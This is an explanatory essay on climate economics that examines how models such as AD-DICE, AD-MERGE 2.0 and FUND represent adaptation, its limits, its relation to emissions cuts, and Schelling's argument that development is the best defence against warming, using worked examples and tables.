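Suppose floods in a warmer climate would cost a river town $20 million a year without any dykes. The existing dykes prevent $15 million of this, which leaves gross damages of $5 million. Higher dykes would prevent $3 million of that $5 million, a protection level of 0.6, and leave residual damages of $2 million. If the modeller instead measures protection relative to having no dykes, the higher dykes prevent $18 million of the $20 million, a protection level of 0.9. Applying that level to the $5 million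 leaves residual damages of only $0.5 million. An emissions cut that prevents a dollar of gross damages then appears to save the town 10 cents instead of 40.

De Bruin and colleagues took the costs and benefits of flood protection from the same database, but they do not state whether the benefits are measured against existing dykes or against no dykes. If against no dykes, AD-MERGE 2.0 overstates what adaptation achieves and understates the value of emissions cuts. The error would matter most in places such as India, where river flooding would cost an estimated 1.8% of GDP in 2050 on a medium emissions path, compared with 0.1% for coastal flooding.

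The river estimates may also be biased in the opposite direction. De Bruin and colleagues divide all expected flood losses by GDP and describe no step that subtracts losses from floods that would happen without climate change. Including those losses would make gross damages too high, especially at low levels of warming, and so lead the planner to spend more on both emissions cuts and adaptation.

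Their other estimates include different amounts of adaptation. For coasts, they ran the same model with and without adaptation, which is the cleanest way to separate gross damages from the benefits of protection. But they count relocation costs as flood damage, even though they also treat retreat from the coast as adaptation. They estimate lost working hours from how people in seven countries respond to daily temperatures, so those estimates already reflect any workplace cooling.

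The energy estimates count the change in heating and cooling bills as gross damage, although running an air conditioner is itself adaptation. The model then applies its protection to total damages, so spending on sea walls or clinics also appears to lower electricity bills. Where energy bills rise, they rise by at most 0.1% of GDP, and in most regions they fall overall because winters are milder.

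## What happens when adaptation reaches its limits?

Even with an accurate estimate of gross damages, a planner can choose the wrong split between mitigation and adaptation by assuming that people will adapt as well as possible. A town may lack the money for a wall, and adaptation can't prevent some losses at any price.

### Hard and soft limits

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, published in 2022, defines an adaptation limit as the point at which adapting can no longer protect people's objectives, or a natural system's needs, from intolerable risks. At a hard limit, no measure would work. Some warm-water coral reefs have already reached one. At a soft limit, measures may exist but people can't currently use them, usually because they lack money, workable institutions or supportive policy. For example, a farmer may know that irrigation would save the crop but be unable to borrow money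 for a pump. The IPCC finds that smallholders in parts of Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America have reached soft limits.

People may face hard limits to adaptation too. The IPCC has medium confidence that scarce fresh water could become a hard limit for small islands once warming passes 1.5 °C.

A town has reached its adaptation limit when it cannot buy any more protection. The planner in AD-DICE has not reached a limit at 4 °C, because it could still buy more protection but chooses to stop after avoiding 48% of gross damages.

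A model can represent both soft and hard limits as a ceiling on the protection level, P, but they require different policies. A government can pay to remove a soft limit, for instance by lending to farmers, while at a hard limit it can only cut emissions or accept the loss.

### How models represent limits

Models most commonly represent limits to adaptation with a cost curve that rises steeply. The original AD-DICE curve still allows full protection at some cost, but the steeper curve that de Bruin and colleagues tested comes much closer to a hard limit. Its published values imply that avoiding half of gross damages costs 2.4% of output, avoiding 60% costs 15%, and avoiding more than about 68% costs more than total world output.

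Amirmoeini and colleagues also estimated a maximum level of adaptation when they calibrated AD-MERGE 2.0. They placed it at the point where further protection would become extremely expensive.

Modellers can also impose a limit by capping P, restricting the adaptation budget or delaying the start of adaptation. This is easier than modelling why people fail to adapt, but the modeller has to choose how severe the limit is.

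### A ceiling on protection at 4 °C

Suppose weak institutions keep P at or below 0.2. The table shows the effect at two temperatures, calculated from the AD-DICE equations. The last row applies the 1 − P rule.

| | 2.3 °C, best P | 2.3 °C, ceiling of 0.2 | 4 °C, best P | 4 °C, ceiling of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection level | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Adaptation costs (% of output) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
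| Residual damages (% of output) | 1.30 | 1.49 | 3.22 | 4.97 |
| Net damages (% of output) | 1.46 | 1.53 | 4.05 | 5.01 |
| Saving per dollar of gross damages prevented | $0.70 | $0.80 | $0.52 | $0.80 |

At 4 °C, the ceiling adds almost 1% of output to net damages and makes an emissions cut about 54% more valuable. At 2.3 °C, it adds only 0.07% of output, and below about 1.4 °C it has no effect, because people would not want more protection than it allows. A government could therefore have weak institutions for decades before discovering how much they add to damages.

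If the limit is soft, the extra 1% of output is also the most that the government should pay each year to remove it.

### The restriction experiments

de Bruin and Dellink (2009), in *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions*, tested seven restrictions on adaptation. They used a later calibration of AD-DICE, based on the 2007 edition of DICE, in which the best P is about 0.25 in the first century and 0.34 afterwards. They ran each restriction at three strengths. Percentages in the first four rows refer to the average optimal amount over time.

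| Restriction | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum adaptation spending | 100% | 50% |
| Minimum adaptation spending | 100% | 150% |
| Maximum protection level | 100% | 50% |
| Minimum protection level | 100% | 150% |
| Delayed start | No adaptation for 50 years | No adaptation for 150 years |
| Slow adjustment | P changes by at most 10% per decade | P never changes |
| Temperature limit | No adaptation above 3.3 °C | No adaptation above 2.3 °C |

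The present value of all climate costs, including mitigation, rises from 9.5% of GDP with optimal adaptation to 11% with none. The increase would be larger if the planner did not respond by cutting emissions more.

Limiting the budget does little harm in these runs because people give up the most expensive measures first. In the AD-DICE equations used in the worked example, halving spending reduces P by only 18%, which adds about 0.1% of output to net damages at 4 °C. A real government might cut its best programmes instead, for example by cancelling a cheap warning system to finish an expensive wall, and would then lose much more.

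Delaying adaptation by a couple of decades matters little, since there is not much damage to prevent early on, but de Bruin and Dellink find relatively high welfare losses from longer delays. Emissions cuts reduce damage too slowly to make up for the missing adaptation.

### Why too much adaptation can be worse than too little

The minimum protection level causes the largest welfare losses of all seven restrictions, followed by minimum spending. De Bruin and Dellink report that extreme minimum protection levels can increase total climate costs about tenfold.

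Too much adaptation can be worse than none because its costs rise steeply. At 2.3 °C in the original AD-DICE equations, doubling P from 0.30 to 0.60 raises adaptation costs twelvefold, to 1.8% of output. Net damages rise to 2.6% of output, compared with 1.9% without adaptation. In general, raising P more than about 64% above its best level leaves people in this version of the model worse off than not adapting at all.

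This is a reason not to promise to prevent nearly all climate damage, but only a weak reason not to spend more on adaptation now. De Bruin and Dellink find that moderate over-adaptation, up to the long-run best level of about a third, is still better than no adaptation, and that reasonably sized errors have small effects. The IPCC judges current adaptation finance insufficient, especially in developing countries, so too little protection is the more common problem.

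Over-investment can do further harm that the model leaves out. The IPCC warns that sea walls can eventually increase people's exposure unless they are part of a long-term plan. If families build houses behind a wall because they feel safe there, a later flood that overtops the wall will destroy more homes.

### When warming ends adaptation

The temperature limit is the closest of the seven to a hard limit. In this experiment, adaptation works normally until the world reaches a certain temperature and then stops working altogether.

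The planner cuts emissions much earlier to keep warming below the limit. In the original AD-DICE equations, losing all adaptation at 3.3 °C would raise net damages from 2.9% to 4.1% of output. At that temperature, preventing a tenth of a degree of warming is normally worth about 0.16% of output. It is worth a further 1.2% of output if it also keeps warming below the limit.

De Bruin and Dellink find that if adaptation fails at 2 °C of warming or less, staying below that limit costs more than it saves. The planner therefore lets warming exceed the limit, and people adapt only in the first few decades.

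Some temperature limits lower the present value of total climate costs but still leave people worse off. The planner spends more on mitigation early, when people are poorer and each dollar matters more to them, and avoids larger losses later, when they are richer. Adding up dollars alone would make these limits look beneficial.

Real limits to adaptation probably arrive less abruptly, because reefs, farms and cities would reach theirs at different temperatures. The value of emissions cuts would therefore rise in many small steps.

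### Planning for adaptation that never happens

de Bruin and Dellink then repeated the experiments with a "naive" planner, who sets emissions cuts on the assumption that adaptation will be optimal. This mistake makes the restrictions up to twice as costly. It matters most when P cannot change over time, and it also matters a lot with the temperature limit.

Mitigation does little to compensate when adaptation starts late, because emissions cuts take effect too slowly. The journal version, *How harmful are restrictions on adapting to climate change?* (de Bruin and Dellink, 2011), therefore concludes that mitigation can compensate for some restrictions on adaptation but not all.

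A government that takes its emissions target from a standard climate-economy model is in the same position as the naive planner.

### What remains after the best adaptation

Much damage can remain even without such restrictions. In the AD-MERGE 2.0 scenario where governments meet their announced pledges and every region adapts optimally, the world warms by 2.0 °C by 2100. Amirmoeini and colleagues report residual damages above 3% of GDP in Africa and India, and impacts above 1.5% in the Middle East and Other Asia (which includes Pakistan, Bangladesh and Indonesia).

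The published damage curves can be used to estimate how much damage adaptation avoids in each region. The first and last columns below are calculated from published figures. Because the reported figures are minimums, the last column is an upper limit on the damage avoided.

| Region | Gross damages at 2 °C (% of GDP) | Reported loss after adaptation (% of GDP) | Share avoided, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
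| Africa | 10.4 | above 3 | 71% |
| India | 4.0 | above 3 | 25% |
| Other Asia | 10.0 | above 1.5 | 85% |
| Middle East | 3.2 | above 1.5 | 54% |

Africa and India end up with similar losses for different reasons. Adaptation may prevent most of the damage in Africa, but gross damages there are so large that a lot remains. India starts with much smaller damages and can avoid at most a quarter of them by adapting. An emissions cut that prevents a dollar of gross damages therefore saves people in India at least 75 cents.

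The gap between India and its neighbours is suspicious. Many farmers and coastal towns in Pakistan and Bangladesh face similar heat and floods, so it is hard to see why adaptation would work so much better there. Part of the difference probably comes from how the modellers estimated adaptation in each region. The large estimated losses in Africa are more believable, but may be too low because they leave out agriculture and assume that every government adapts optimally.

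### Losses that money does not measure well

The IPCC has low confidence in estimates of total global economic damage because the estimates are neither comparable nor robust. Some losses that are hardest to price are also hardest to prevent by adapting.

None of the six impacts in AD-MERGE 2.0 covers ecosystems. The IPCC reports that climate change has already driven some species extinct. A modeller could assign a dollar value to such losses, but models of this kind subtract damage from output, so enough economic growth can make up for any loss. This assumption fits damage that a richer country can repair, such as a destroyed bridge, but not the extinction of a species.

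AD-MERGE 2.0 does count deaths, valuing each at 200 times the region's GDP per person. That is $400,000 where GDP per person is $2,000, and $12 million where it is $60,000. Amirmoeini and colleagues also use Negishi weights, which make an extra dollar count equally in rich and poor regions, so the planner would treat thirty deaths in the poorer region as equal to one in the richer region.

The loss of a place is even harder to price. A model can include what a family spends on moving inland and the value of the land it leaves, but it has no obvious way to include the loss of a village where the family's ancestors are buried. De Bruin and Dellink treat such attachments as barriers to adaptation, noting that people often refuse to leave their homes even after disasters and that some crops have religious or cultural meaning. But a family that refuses to move may value its home above the figure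 used in the model, in which case staying is not a mistake.

Including these losses would probably favour mitigation, because adaptation does little to prevent many of them. If adaptation cannot protect a reef, an emissions cut that prevents a dollar of damage to it is worth the full dollar, because adaptation would have prevented none of that damage. The size of the shift towards mitigation depends on the values assigned to reefs, lives and villages, which people disagree about.

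### Putting institutions into the models

van Maanen, Lissner and colleagues (2023), in *Representation of adaptation in quantitative climate assessments*, argue that current models represent adaptation poorly, and suggest where modellers could start to improve them. A presentation published by ISIMIP, a project that compares models of climate impacts, divides the problem between two kinds of IAM. Cost-benefit models such as DICE include adaptation, but in a simplified form based on old data. Process-based models, which describe energy and land use in more detail, typically leave out both climate impacts and adaptation.

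One way forward is to estimate how well different societies can adapt. *Towards scenario representation of adaptive capacity for global climate change assessments* (Andrijevic, Schleussner and colleagues, 2023) proposes ways to do this within the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a widely used set of scenarios for how societies might develop. These scenarios already include GDP, population, governance and gender equality. Ignoring differences in the ability to adapt may lead researchers to underestimate risks, according to Lab Manager.

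A modeller could use such estimates to set a different ceiling on P for each country and decade. The ceiling might start at 0.2 in a country with weak institutions and rise as they improve. It is harder to find evidence for how much a particular improvement, such as a better civil service, would raise the ceiling.

AD-MERGE 2.0 does not yet do this. Amirmoeini and colleagues say the data they used partly reflect some constraints, but they leave financing and institutional constraints to future work.

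### Do limits move?

An optimist can reply that today's limits are a poor guide to those of 2100. By then, farmers may have seeds that tolerate more heat, and a small island short of fresh water may be able to afford desalination. As incomes grow, people can also pay for clinics and air conditioning. The IPCC says that people can overcome soft limits by removing financial, institutional and policy constraints.

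The AD-DICE equations support this reply for soft limits. Raising the ceiling on P at 4 °C from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts net damages from 5.0% to 4.2% of output. This removes almost nine tenths of the harm caused by the ceiling, even though P is still below its best level of 0.48. Governments can therefore gain most of the benefit without perfect institutions, though the calculation leaves out the cost of improving them.

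The reply is weaker for ecosystems, since higher incomes do not help a reef survive warmer water. Warming can also make soft limits harder to remove. The IPCC notes that climate damage slows economic growth and leaves governments less money for adaptation, particularly in the poorest countries.

The planner also has to set emissions cuts decades before learning whether the limits have moved. If P turns out to have stayed at 0.2, it will be too late to make the extra cuts that would have been worthwhile.

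## Does more adaptation mean less mitigation?

A government that spends more on sea walls and clinics may have less reason to cut emissions. Some economists call adaptation and mitigation substitutes, and others call them complements. Klein, Watkiss and Benzie (2015) reviewed the literature in *The complementarity and comparability of climate change adaptation and mitigation* and found that definitions and viewpoints differ. Part of the disagreement is therefore only about definitions.

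### Three separate claims

Two measures are substitutes if more of one lowers the marginal value of the other, and complements if it raises it. Writers on climate policy often run together three claims:

- Each measure lowers the marginal value of the other.
- If adaptation becomes cheaper, the planner should cut emissions less.
- The best policy includes both measures.

The first two claims mean that mitigation and adaptation are substitutes. The third is true of many substitutes and many complements, so it can't be used to determine which they are.

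A small model illustrates this. Suppose a country faces $100 billion of gross damages. Emissions cuts prevent a fraction m of the damage, and adaptation prevents a fraction P of what is left. In billions of dollars, the country's total cost is:

100 × (1 − m) × (1 − P) + 150m² + 150P²

The first term is residual damages, and the other two are the costs of mitigation and adaptation. Without adaptation, an emissions cut that prevents 1% of gross damages saves $1 billion. If P is 0.25, the same cut saves $0.75 billion, following the 1 − P rule in AD-DICE.

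| Case | Damage that emissions cuts prevent | Share of the rest that adaptation prevents | Total cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25% | 25% | 75 |
| Adaptation a third cheaper | 20% | 40% | 70 |
| Gross damages twice as high | 40% | 40% | 120 |

When adaptation becomes a third cheaper, the planner adapts more and cuts emissions less, consistent with the second claim, but still uses both. In the starting case, the country would pay $83 billion if it used only one measure, compared with $75 billion for the mix. The first steps of each measure are so cheap that giving up either one wastes money. De Bruin and colleagues make a similar point about AD-DICE, where full adaptation always costs too much to be the best choice, so the planner needs mitigation too.

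The second claim is compatible with AD-DICE and DICE producing nearly the same emissions cuts, because DICE already assumed that people adapt. *International Cooperation on Climate Change Adaptation from an Economic Perspective* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) finds the same match in a regional model, as long as people adapt optimally.

Campaigners sometimes worry instead that talk of adaptation will make voters less willing to pay for emissions cuts. A model of a planner's optimal choice cannot settle whether they are right. News of a planned sea wall might reassure people that the danger is under control or persuade them that it is real.

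### Why both can rise together

In the last row of the table, gross damages double and the planner does more mitigation and more adaptation. The two are still substitutes, since the equation has the same form as before. But higher damages make both more valuable, and here that effect outweighs the substitution between them.

If a government strengthens both its flood defences and its emissions target after a bad storm, that is therefore not evidence that the two are complements. To test for complementarity, an economist has to make one measure cheaper, keep everything else the same, and see what happens to the other.

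Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013), in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?*, call the two measures complements only if a fall in the cost of mitigation would lead the planner to do more of both. Across a range of models, they find that the two are generally substitutes, although they accept that the best policy usually includes both and that both should increase if people come to expect more damage.

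### What a fixed target does

In *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2011) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that adaptation and mitigation are "complements rather than substitutes". They used the version of AD-WITCH with adaptive capacity and assumed that countries agree to stabilise greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Each country receives emission permits in proportion to its population and can trade them freely.

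The table gives their discounted costs from 2005 to 2100, in trillions of dollars.

| | Adaptation only | Mitigation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | 0 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| Adaptation | 7.4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Residual damages | 36.5 | 36.1 | 29.6 |
| Total | 43.9 | 65.7 | 65.4 |

Using both measures costs $0.3 trillion less than mitigation alone, a saving of 0.4%. This supports the third claim, that adaptation belongs in the policy. The saving cannot show that the two are complements, because an extra option rarely makes a planner worse off, even if it closely resembles an existing one. Bosello and colleagues describe their result as an example of the rule that two instruments can do no worse than one.

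In 2030 and 2050, total costs are slightly higher with both measures than with mitigation alone, and the damage that adaptation prevents outweighs the extra spending only later. Over the century, rich countries' total costs rise from $24.5 trillion to $26.8 trillion when everyone can adapt, while costs in the rest of the world fall from $41.2 trillion to $38.7 trillion.

The same figures are good evidence of substitution. When countries pursue the emissions target, they spend 52% less on adaptation (66% less in the rich countries of the OECD and 47% less elsewhere). Bosello and colleagues acknowledge this crowding out and write of the "mild substitutability" of mitigation and adaptation.

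However, the model cannot show whether adaptation reduces the best amount of mitigation, because concentrations have to end up at 550 parts per million however much countries adapt. Under this target, mitigation spending rises by 9% when countries can adapt. Bosello and colleagues explain that people who can adapt can live with more damage, and therefore more emissions, so countries have to work harder to meet the target. Without a target, the same willingness to emit more would probably lead to smaller emissions cuts.

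The fixed target also weakens their conclusion that the ability to adapt does not justify postponing mitigation, because countries that have to meet it have limited room to postpone. Their better argument for acting early is that the carbon cycle and the energy system respond slowly, which is true with or without a target.

Adaptation alone costs a third less than meeting the target with both measures, so a planner who counted only these costs up to 2100 would not choose the target. Bosello and colleagues defend strong mitigation because it makes catastrophes less likely, and they call adaptation "nearly useless" for that purpose. If a government set its target for that reason, cheaper sea walls are a poor reason to relax it. But this argument depends on catastrophes, which the costs in the table leave out, and it does not mean that the two measures are complements.

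The journal version, *Adaptation can help mitigation* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2013), makes a more careful claim. It calls adaptation and mitigation "strategic complements rather than mutually exclusive", in the sense that a policy with both costs less than mitigation alone, and drops the phrase "rather than substitutes". The results support this claim, though "complements" is a confusing word for it.

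In the working paper, Bosello and colleagues also use "complements" in this way for different kinds of adaptation. Spending on adaptive capacity and spending on direct protection both grow as damages rise, and they call the two "mild economic substitutes and accordingly strategic complements". They set the elasticity of substitution between the two at 1.2, so the two are substitutes in the model by assumption.

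### Lowering the chance of harm or its severity

Most of these models treat damage as certain once the temperature is known. *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy* (Kane and Shogren, 2000) instead applies the theory of endogenous risk, in which people can change the risks they face. Mitigation mainly makes a harmful event less likely, while adaptation mainly makes it less severe.

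Suppose a coastal region has a 10% chance of a storm surge that would cost $50 billion. An emissions cut that lowers the chance to 8% reduces the expected loss by $1 billion. If the region first builds walls that would halve the loss, the same cut is worth only $0.5 billion. Similarly, the walls reduce the expected loss by $2.5 billion if the chance of a surge is 10%, but by only $2 billion if it is 8%. The two measures are again substitutes, because expected loss is the chance of the event multiplied by its size.

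If people are especially averse to large losses, the walls more than halve the value of the emissions cut, because they remove the worst part of the loss.

Households and firms adapt without waiting for a government plan. According to the IPCC's *Adaptation and Mitigation Costs and the Linkages between Them*, a policymaker who ignores this when choosing how much to cut emissions is likely to pay more than necessary without reducing climate risk any further. The IPCC adds that governments often treat mitigation as climate policy and adaptation as a response to natural hazards, which can bias the estimated cost of each.

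*Policy tradeoffs under risk of abrupt climate change* (Tsur and Zemel, 2015) makes the same division for abrupt events. Mitigation delays or prevents the event, and adaptation limits the damage if it happens. The balance between them can therefore change suddenly. Cai describes models in which the social cost of carbon is high before a tipping point, because emissions cuts might still prevent it. After the tipping point, the social cost of carbon drops at once because emissions cuts can no longer stop the damage, but the damage develops slowly enough that people still have time to adapt. The social cost of carbon may rise instead if the first event makes others more likely.

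### When emissions cuts make adaptation cheaper

Ingham and colleagues find that mitigation and adaptation can be complements in one special case, when the cost of adaptation depends on the amount of mitigation. Mitigation might lower that cost by slowing warming. A farmer with thirty years to change crops can replace machinery as it wears out, while a farmer with ten years may have to scrap it early.

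In the model with $100 billion of gross damages, the best protection level is 33% if nobody cuts emissions. An emissions cut that prevents a quarter of the damage lowers that level to 25%, because less damage remains to adapt to. But if the cut also makes adaptation a quarter cheaper, the best level stays at 33%, and if it makes adaptation 40% cheaper, the level rises to 42%. Mitigation and adaptation are complements in this model only if emissions cuts reduce the cost of adaptation by a larger percentage than they reduce damage.

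Yohe and Strzepek (2007), in *Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools*, studied how mitigation affects adaptation to flooding along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers in India. They found that if climate change is smooth and manageable, mitigation makes adaptation better at keeping floods below the level people can tolerate. If the effects vary over time, mitigation may make adaptation less productive in some periods.

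The limits to adaptation discussed in the previous section can have the same effect. If emissions cuts keep the world below the temperature at which adaptation stops working, better adaptation makes the cuts more valuable, because people would lose more if warming passed that temperature.

AD-DICE and AD-MERGE 2.0 mostly rule out this kind of complementarity by assumption, because in both models the cost of a given level of protection does not depend on temperature. When adaptation reduces or delays emissions cuts in these models, as with the two-decade delay in AD-MERGE 2.0, it does so partly because the equations allow almost no other result. The effect's direction is still plausible, but the models may exaggerate its size.

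### Deciding before the facts are known

The IPCC (2007) describes climate policy as a series of decisions that people can adjust as they learn. They can often delay reactive adaptation until they know more, but they have to pay for emissions cuts and sea walls earlier.

Suppose a country is equally likely to face mild warming, which would do $20 billion of damage, or severe warming, which would do $120 billion. It can spend $24 billion on emissions cuts that prevent 40% of the damage in either case, but only if it acts now. It can also spend $20 billion on adaptation that halves whatever damage remains. This could be a sea wall, which the country has to build now, or a reactive measure, which can wait until the country knows how severe the warming is.

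| Expected total cost ($bn) | No emissions cuts | Emissions cuts now |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 70 | 66 |
| Sea wall now | 55 | 65 |
| Adaptation after learning | 50 | 58 |

Without emissions cuts, waiting to adapt saves $5 billion on average. There is a 50% chance of the mild case, in which waiting saves the country $10 billion, because it avoids spending $20 billion on protection that would have prevented only $10 billion of damage. Economists call the value of being able to wait an option value.

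The gain from waiting depends on late adaptation working as well as early adaptation. If waiting raised severe damage from the $60 billion that remains with a wall to more than $70 billion, the country would do better to build the wall now.

The option to adapt also affects whether the country should cut emissions now. Without adaptation, the cuts lower the expected cost from $70 billion to $66 billion, but with adaptation after learning, they raise it from $50 billion to $58 billion. The country no longer needs to cut emissions now as a precaution, because it can respond to bad news by adapting. In this example the cuts are all or nothing, but a country that could choose their size might make smaller cuts instead of none.

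This result relies on adaptation working when warming is severe. If the country must decide on emissions before it knows whether adaptation will work, the cuts are worthwhile once the chance of failure is above two in three. Larger damages would lower that threshold.

*Climate change, mitigation and adaptation with uncertainty and learning* studies the same question with a formal model. Emissions are hard to reverse, which is a reason to cut them early in case later news is bad. Including adaptation in the model weakens this reason for early cuts.

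Uncertainty can also make adaptation and mitigation complements, according to *Implications of a lowered damage trajectory for mitigation*. In this model, damages grow unpredictably, and mitigation is a single large investment that the government can postpone. Reactive adaptation reduces damages in proportion to their size, which lowers the expected benefit of the investment. But it also makes future damages vary less, so the government gains less by waiting to see how they develop. If the second effect is stronger, adaptation leads to more mitigation. (The abstract reverses the direction of the two effects, but its conclusion makes sense only with the directions given here.) Adaptation in advance, which lowers the whole path of damages, is always a substitute for mitigation in this model.

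*Adapting to Climate Change*, which adds random events to a DICE-type model, finds that uncertainty about technology growth hardly changes the best mix of mitigation and adaptation.

Lecocq and Shalizi argue that uncertainty about where damage will fall weakens the case for building local defences in advance, compared with mitigation and with adaptation after the harm arrives. Suppose a flood will do $8 million of damage to one of ten towns, and a $2 million wall around that town would prevent it. If the government knows which town is at risk, it can spend $2 million to save $8 million. If it doesn't know, it would have to spend $20 million on ten walls to be sure of preventing the same damage. Cutting emissions reduces the damage wherever it falls, so its value doesn't depend on knowing the location. Movable defences, such as emergency pumps, also keep much of their value when the location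 is uncertain.

### Air conditioners and trees

Adaptation and mitigation can also affect each other physically. The IPCC's *Inter-relationships in a climate policy portfolio* (2007) draws on an inventory of many such links from published studies.

Suppose an air conditioner uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and a coal-heavy grid emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide to supply it. At the DICE-2023 estimate of $59 of harm per tonne, those emissions do about $47 of harm. If the household values the cooling at $30 a year more than it pays for the machine and the electricity, the air conditioner does more harm than good. On a grid with almost no emissions, the same air conditioner is worthwhile. Cleaner electricity therefore raises the optimal amount of air conditioning, so the two are complements in the strict sense. The same applies to desalination plants and flood pumps, which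 also use a lot of power.

More air conditioning is a reason to clean up the grid, but a government that encourages people to buy air conditioners without changing its power stations would increase emissions.

Trees can contribute to both adaptation and mitigation. Suppose a street tree costs $200 over its life, gives shade worth $160 and stores a tonne of carbon dioxide worth $59. A city department that counted only the shade or only the carbon would not plant it, but together the benefits are worth $219. The carbon storage is worth less if the tree dies early and releases the carbon, and in a dry region the tree may need water that farmers are also relying on to adapt.

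## Is economic growth the best adaptation?

The models described so far take economic growth as given and calculate how people should spend the income it brings. But growth can itself protect people from warming. A family that earns more can buy an air conditioner or leave farming, and a richer government can pay for clinics and storm shelters. In 1992 the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that poor countries' best defence against climate change might be their own development.

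### Schelling's argument

Schelling writes in an Econlib encyclopedia entry that poor countries depend heavily on farming and that climate-sensitive diseases affect hundreds of millions of their people. As these countries develop, fewer people farm. He argues that if incomes grow as fast over the next forty years as over the last forty, people should become less vulnerable and need to worry less about the climate. He later said, in remarks reported by Newswise, that reducing child hunger would greatly weaken the effect of climate change on health.

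Schelling thought that if rich countries were willing to make large sacrifices to spare Bangladesh floods a century from now, Bangladeshis would rather have the money today (Tol 2026, *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling to the economics of climate*). They are poorer than their great-grandchildren will probably be, so each dollar matters more to them.

The case for putting development ahead of emissions cuts depends on three claims:

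- People become less vulnerable to warming as their incomes rise.
- Rich countries can raise those incomes with aid.
- Money that rich countries spend on emissions cuts would otherwise go to development.

Cost-benefit analysis already includes part of this argument. In DICE-2023, an emissions cut has to return more than the discount rate, about 4.5% a year in the near term, so it competes with other investments. Schelling's alternative sets a higher standard, because the money would go to people who are poor now and might also reduce the damage they later suffer from warming.

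### How damage changes with income

*Climate Change, Adaptation and Economic Growth* (Bowen, Cochrane and Fankhauser) describes a broad consensus that growth and development help to reduce vulnerability. The mortality projections of Carleton and colleagues fit this view, since in them income growth prevents more deaths than adaptation to the new climate does.

Anthoff and Tol (2011) tested the claim in *Schelling's Conjecture on Climate and Development* using FUND, an IAM that divides the world into 16 regions and models each type of harm separately. They calculated the income elasticity of damages, the percentage change in a region's damage when its income is 1% higher and warming is the same.

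Suppose a person earns $1,000 a year and loses $50 of it to warming. The table shows the loss if that person's income doubles.

| Income elasticity | Loss after income doubles ($) | Share of income lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 33 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 7.1 |

DICE assumes an elasticity of 1, so a given amount of warming always destroys the same share of output. In FUND, the elasticity varies by region and decade. These are the results for sub-Saharan Africa, with income in 1995 dollars:

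| Year | Income per person ($) | Income elasticity of damages |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 606 | −0.60 |
| 2030 | 984 | −0.09 |
| 2050 | 1,580 | 0.29 |
| 2100 | 5,170 | 0.77 |

At first, extra income reduces damage even in dollars, because malaria and diarrhoea cause much of the harm and deaths from both fall quickly as people escape extreme poverty. This effect has mostly disappeared by 2040. Extra income reduces harmful impacts in dollars in only one other region, the former Soviet Union, and only in 2010. In Western Europe, the elasticity falls from 3.03 in 2030 to 0.92 by 2100. FUND assumes that the cost of some harms, including lost species and wetlands, grows faster than income.

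Anthoff and Tol conclude that Schelling was right about very poor regions but not in general. But their test is stricter than his argument requires. With an elasticity of 0.77, people who become twice as rich lose about 70% more dollars to warming but a 15% smaller share of their income, and they are much better off overall. The test also compares only the direction of each effect, so it cannot show whether a dollar does more good as aid or as an emissions cut.

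The elasticities depend on what FUND assumes about each type of harm and about growth. Anthoff and Tol note that today's poorest regions develop quickly in almost all scenarios. If some regions stay poor all century, extra income could remain an effective defence there for much longer. The analysis also leaves out catastrophes.

Few other models let vulnerability fall as incomes rise. Tol reports that Nordhaus left this out of DICE because, if growth raises emissions but lowers vulnerability, the model might have several locally best paths, and the program could stop at one that isn't the best overall. Tol added the effect to the 2016 edition of DICE, letting the share of output lost fall by 0.36% for each 1% rise in income, and found a single best path. On that assumption, people who are five times as rich lose a 44% smaller share of their income at the same temperature.

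How growth affects vulnerability matters for emissions policy. Tol estimates that the social cost of carbon is about $34 per tonne of carbon dioxide lower if vulnerability falls with growth than if it stays constant, and $16 higher if vulnerability rises. *Optimal Climate Policy and the Future of World Economic Development* (Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues, 2019) likewise finds that the future of poor countries matters for the best climate policy in much the same way as the discount rate and concern about inequality.

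### What aid can buy

Malaria was an early test case. In *Vector-borne diseases, development & climate change*, Tol and Dowlatabadi (2001) separated the effect of warming on malaria from the effect of population growth, using a model where economic development also affects outbreaks. They found that overambitious emissions cuts could make matters worse.

Suppose malaria deaths are inversely proportional to income and warming would raise them by 10%. A climate policy that prevented all the warming but left people 15% poorer would raise deaths by 18%. But the incomes of poor countries would have to fall a long way for this to happen. Tol's own runs of DICE suggest that emissions cuts are not expensive enough to slow growth and raise vulnerability materially.

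Tol used the FUND model in *Emission abatement versus development as strategies to reduce vulnerability to climate change* (2005) to test whether development aid reduces climate impacts more than emissions cuts do. Aid was slightly less effective than emissions cuts in Asia but clearly more effective in Latin America. Looking back in 2026 on this and two later papers, he describes the results as mixed and the model as crude. The model treats aid only as a transfer of income, whereas donors can pay for health, schools or better government.

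Tol points to two programmes that did far better than a plain transfer might. Warning systems and shelters were the main reason that the death toll from a major storm or flood in Bangladesh fell from hundreds of thousands to hundreds. Annual malaria deaths across Africa fell by half, which Tol attributes to bed nets. Foreign donors paid for a substantial part of both programmes. But shelters and bed nets are targeted protection, and they worked while the recipients were still poor, so their success is good evidence for aid but weaker evidence that growth is the best defence.

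Other aid has failed. Donors supported a "Great Green Wall" of vegetation to hold back the desert in Africa, but the money disappeared or went to waste. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that aid often harms development by weakening a country's institutions, and that poor countries should plan their own adaptation. Tol accepts that his 2005 study may have been too optimistic in assuming that foreign donations would bring steady progress. The study may also have been too pessimistic, because it left out programmes as effective as the shelters.

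### Would the money go to development?

Schelling himself doubted that rich countries would spend the money on the poor. He found it strange that people might give up one or two per cent of national income for fifty years to help future Indians and Chinese, but not a tenth of that to help those alive now. He saw little sign that voters wanted to sacrifice more for either group.

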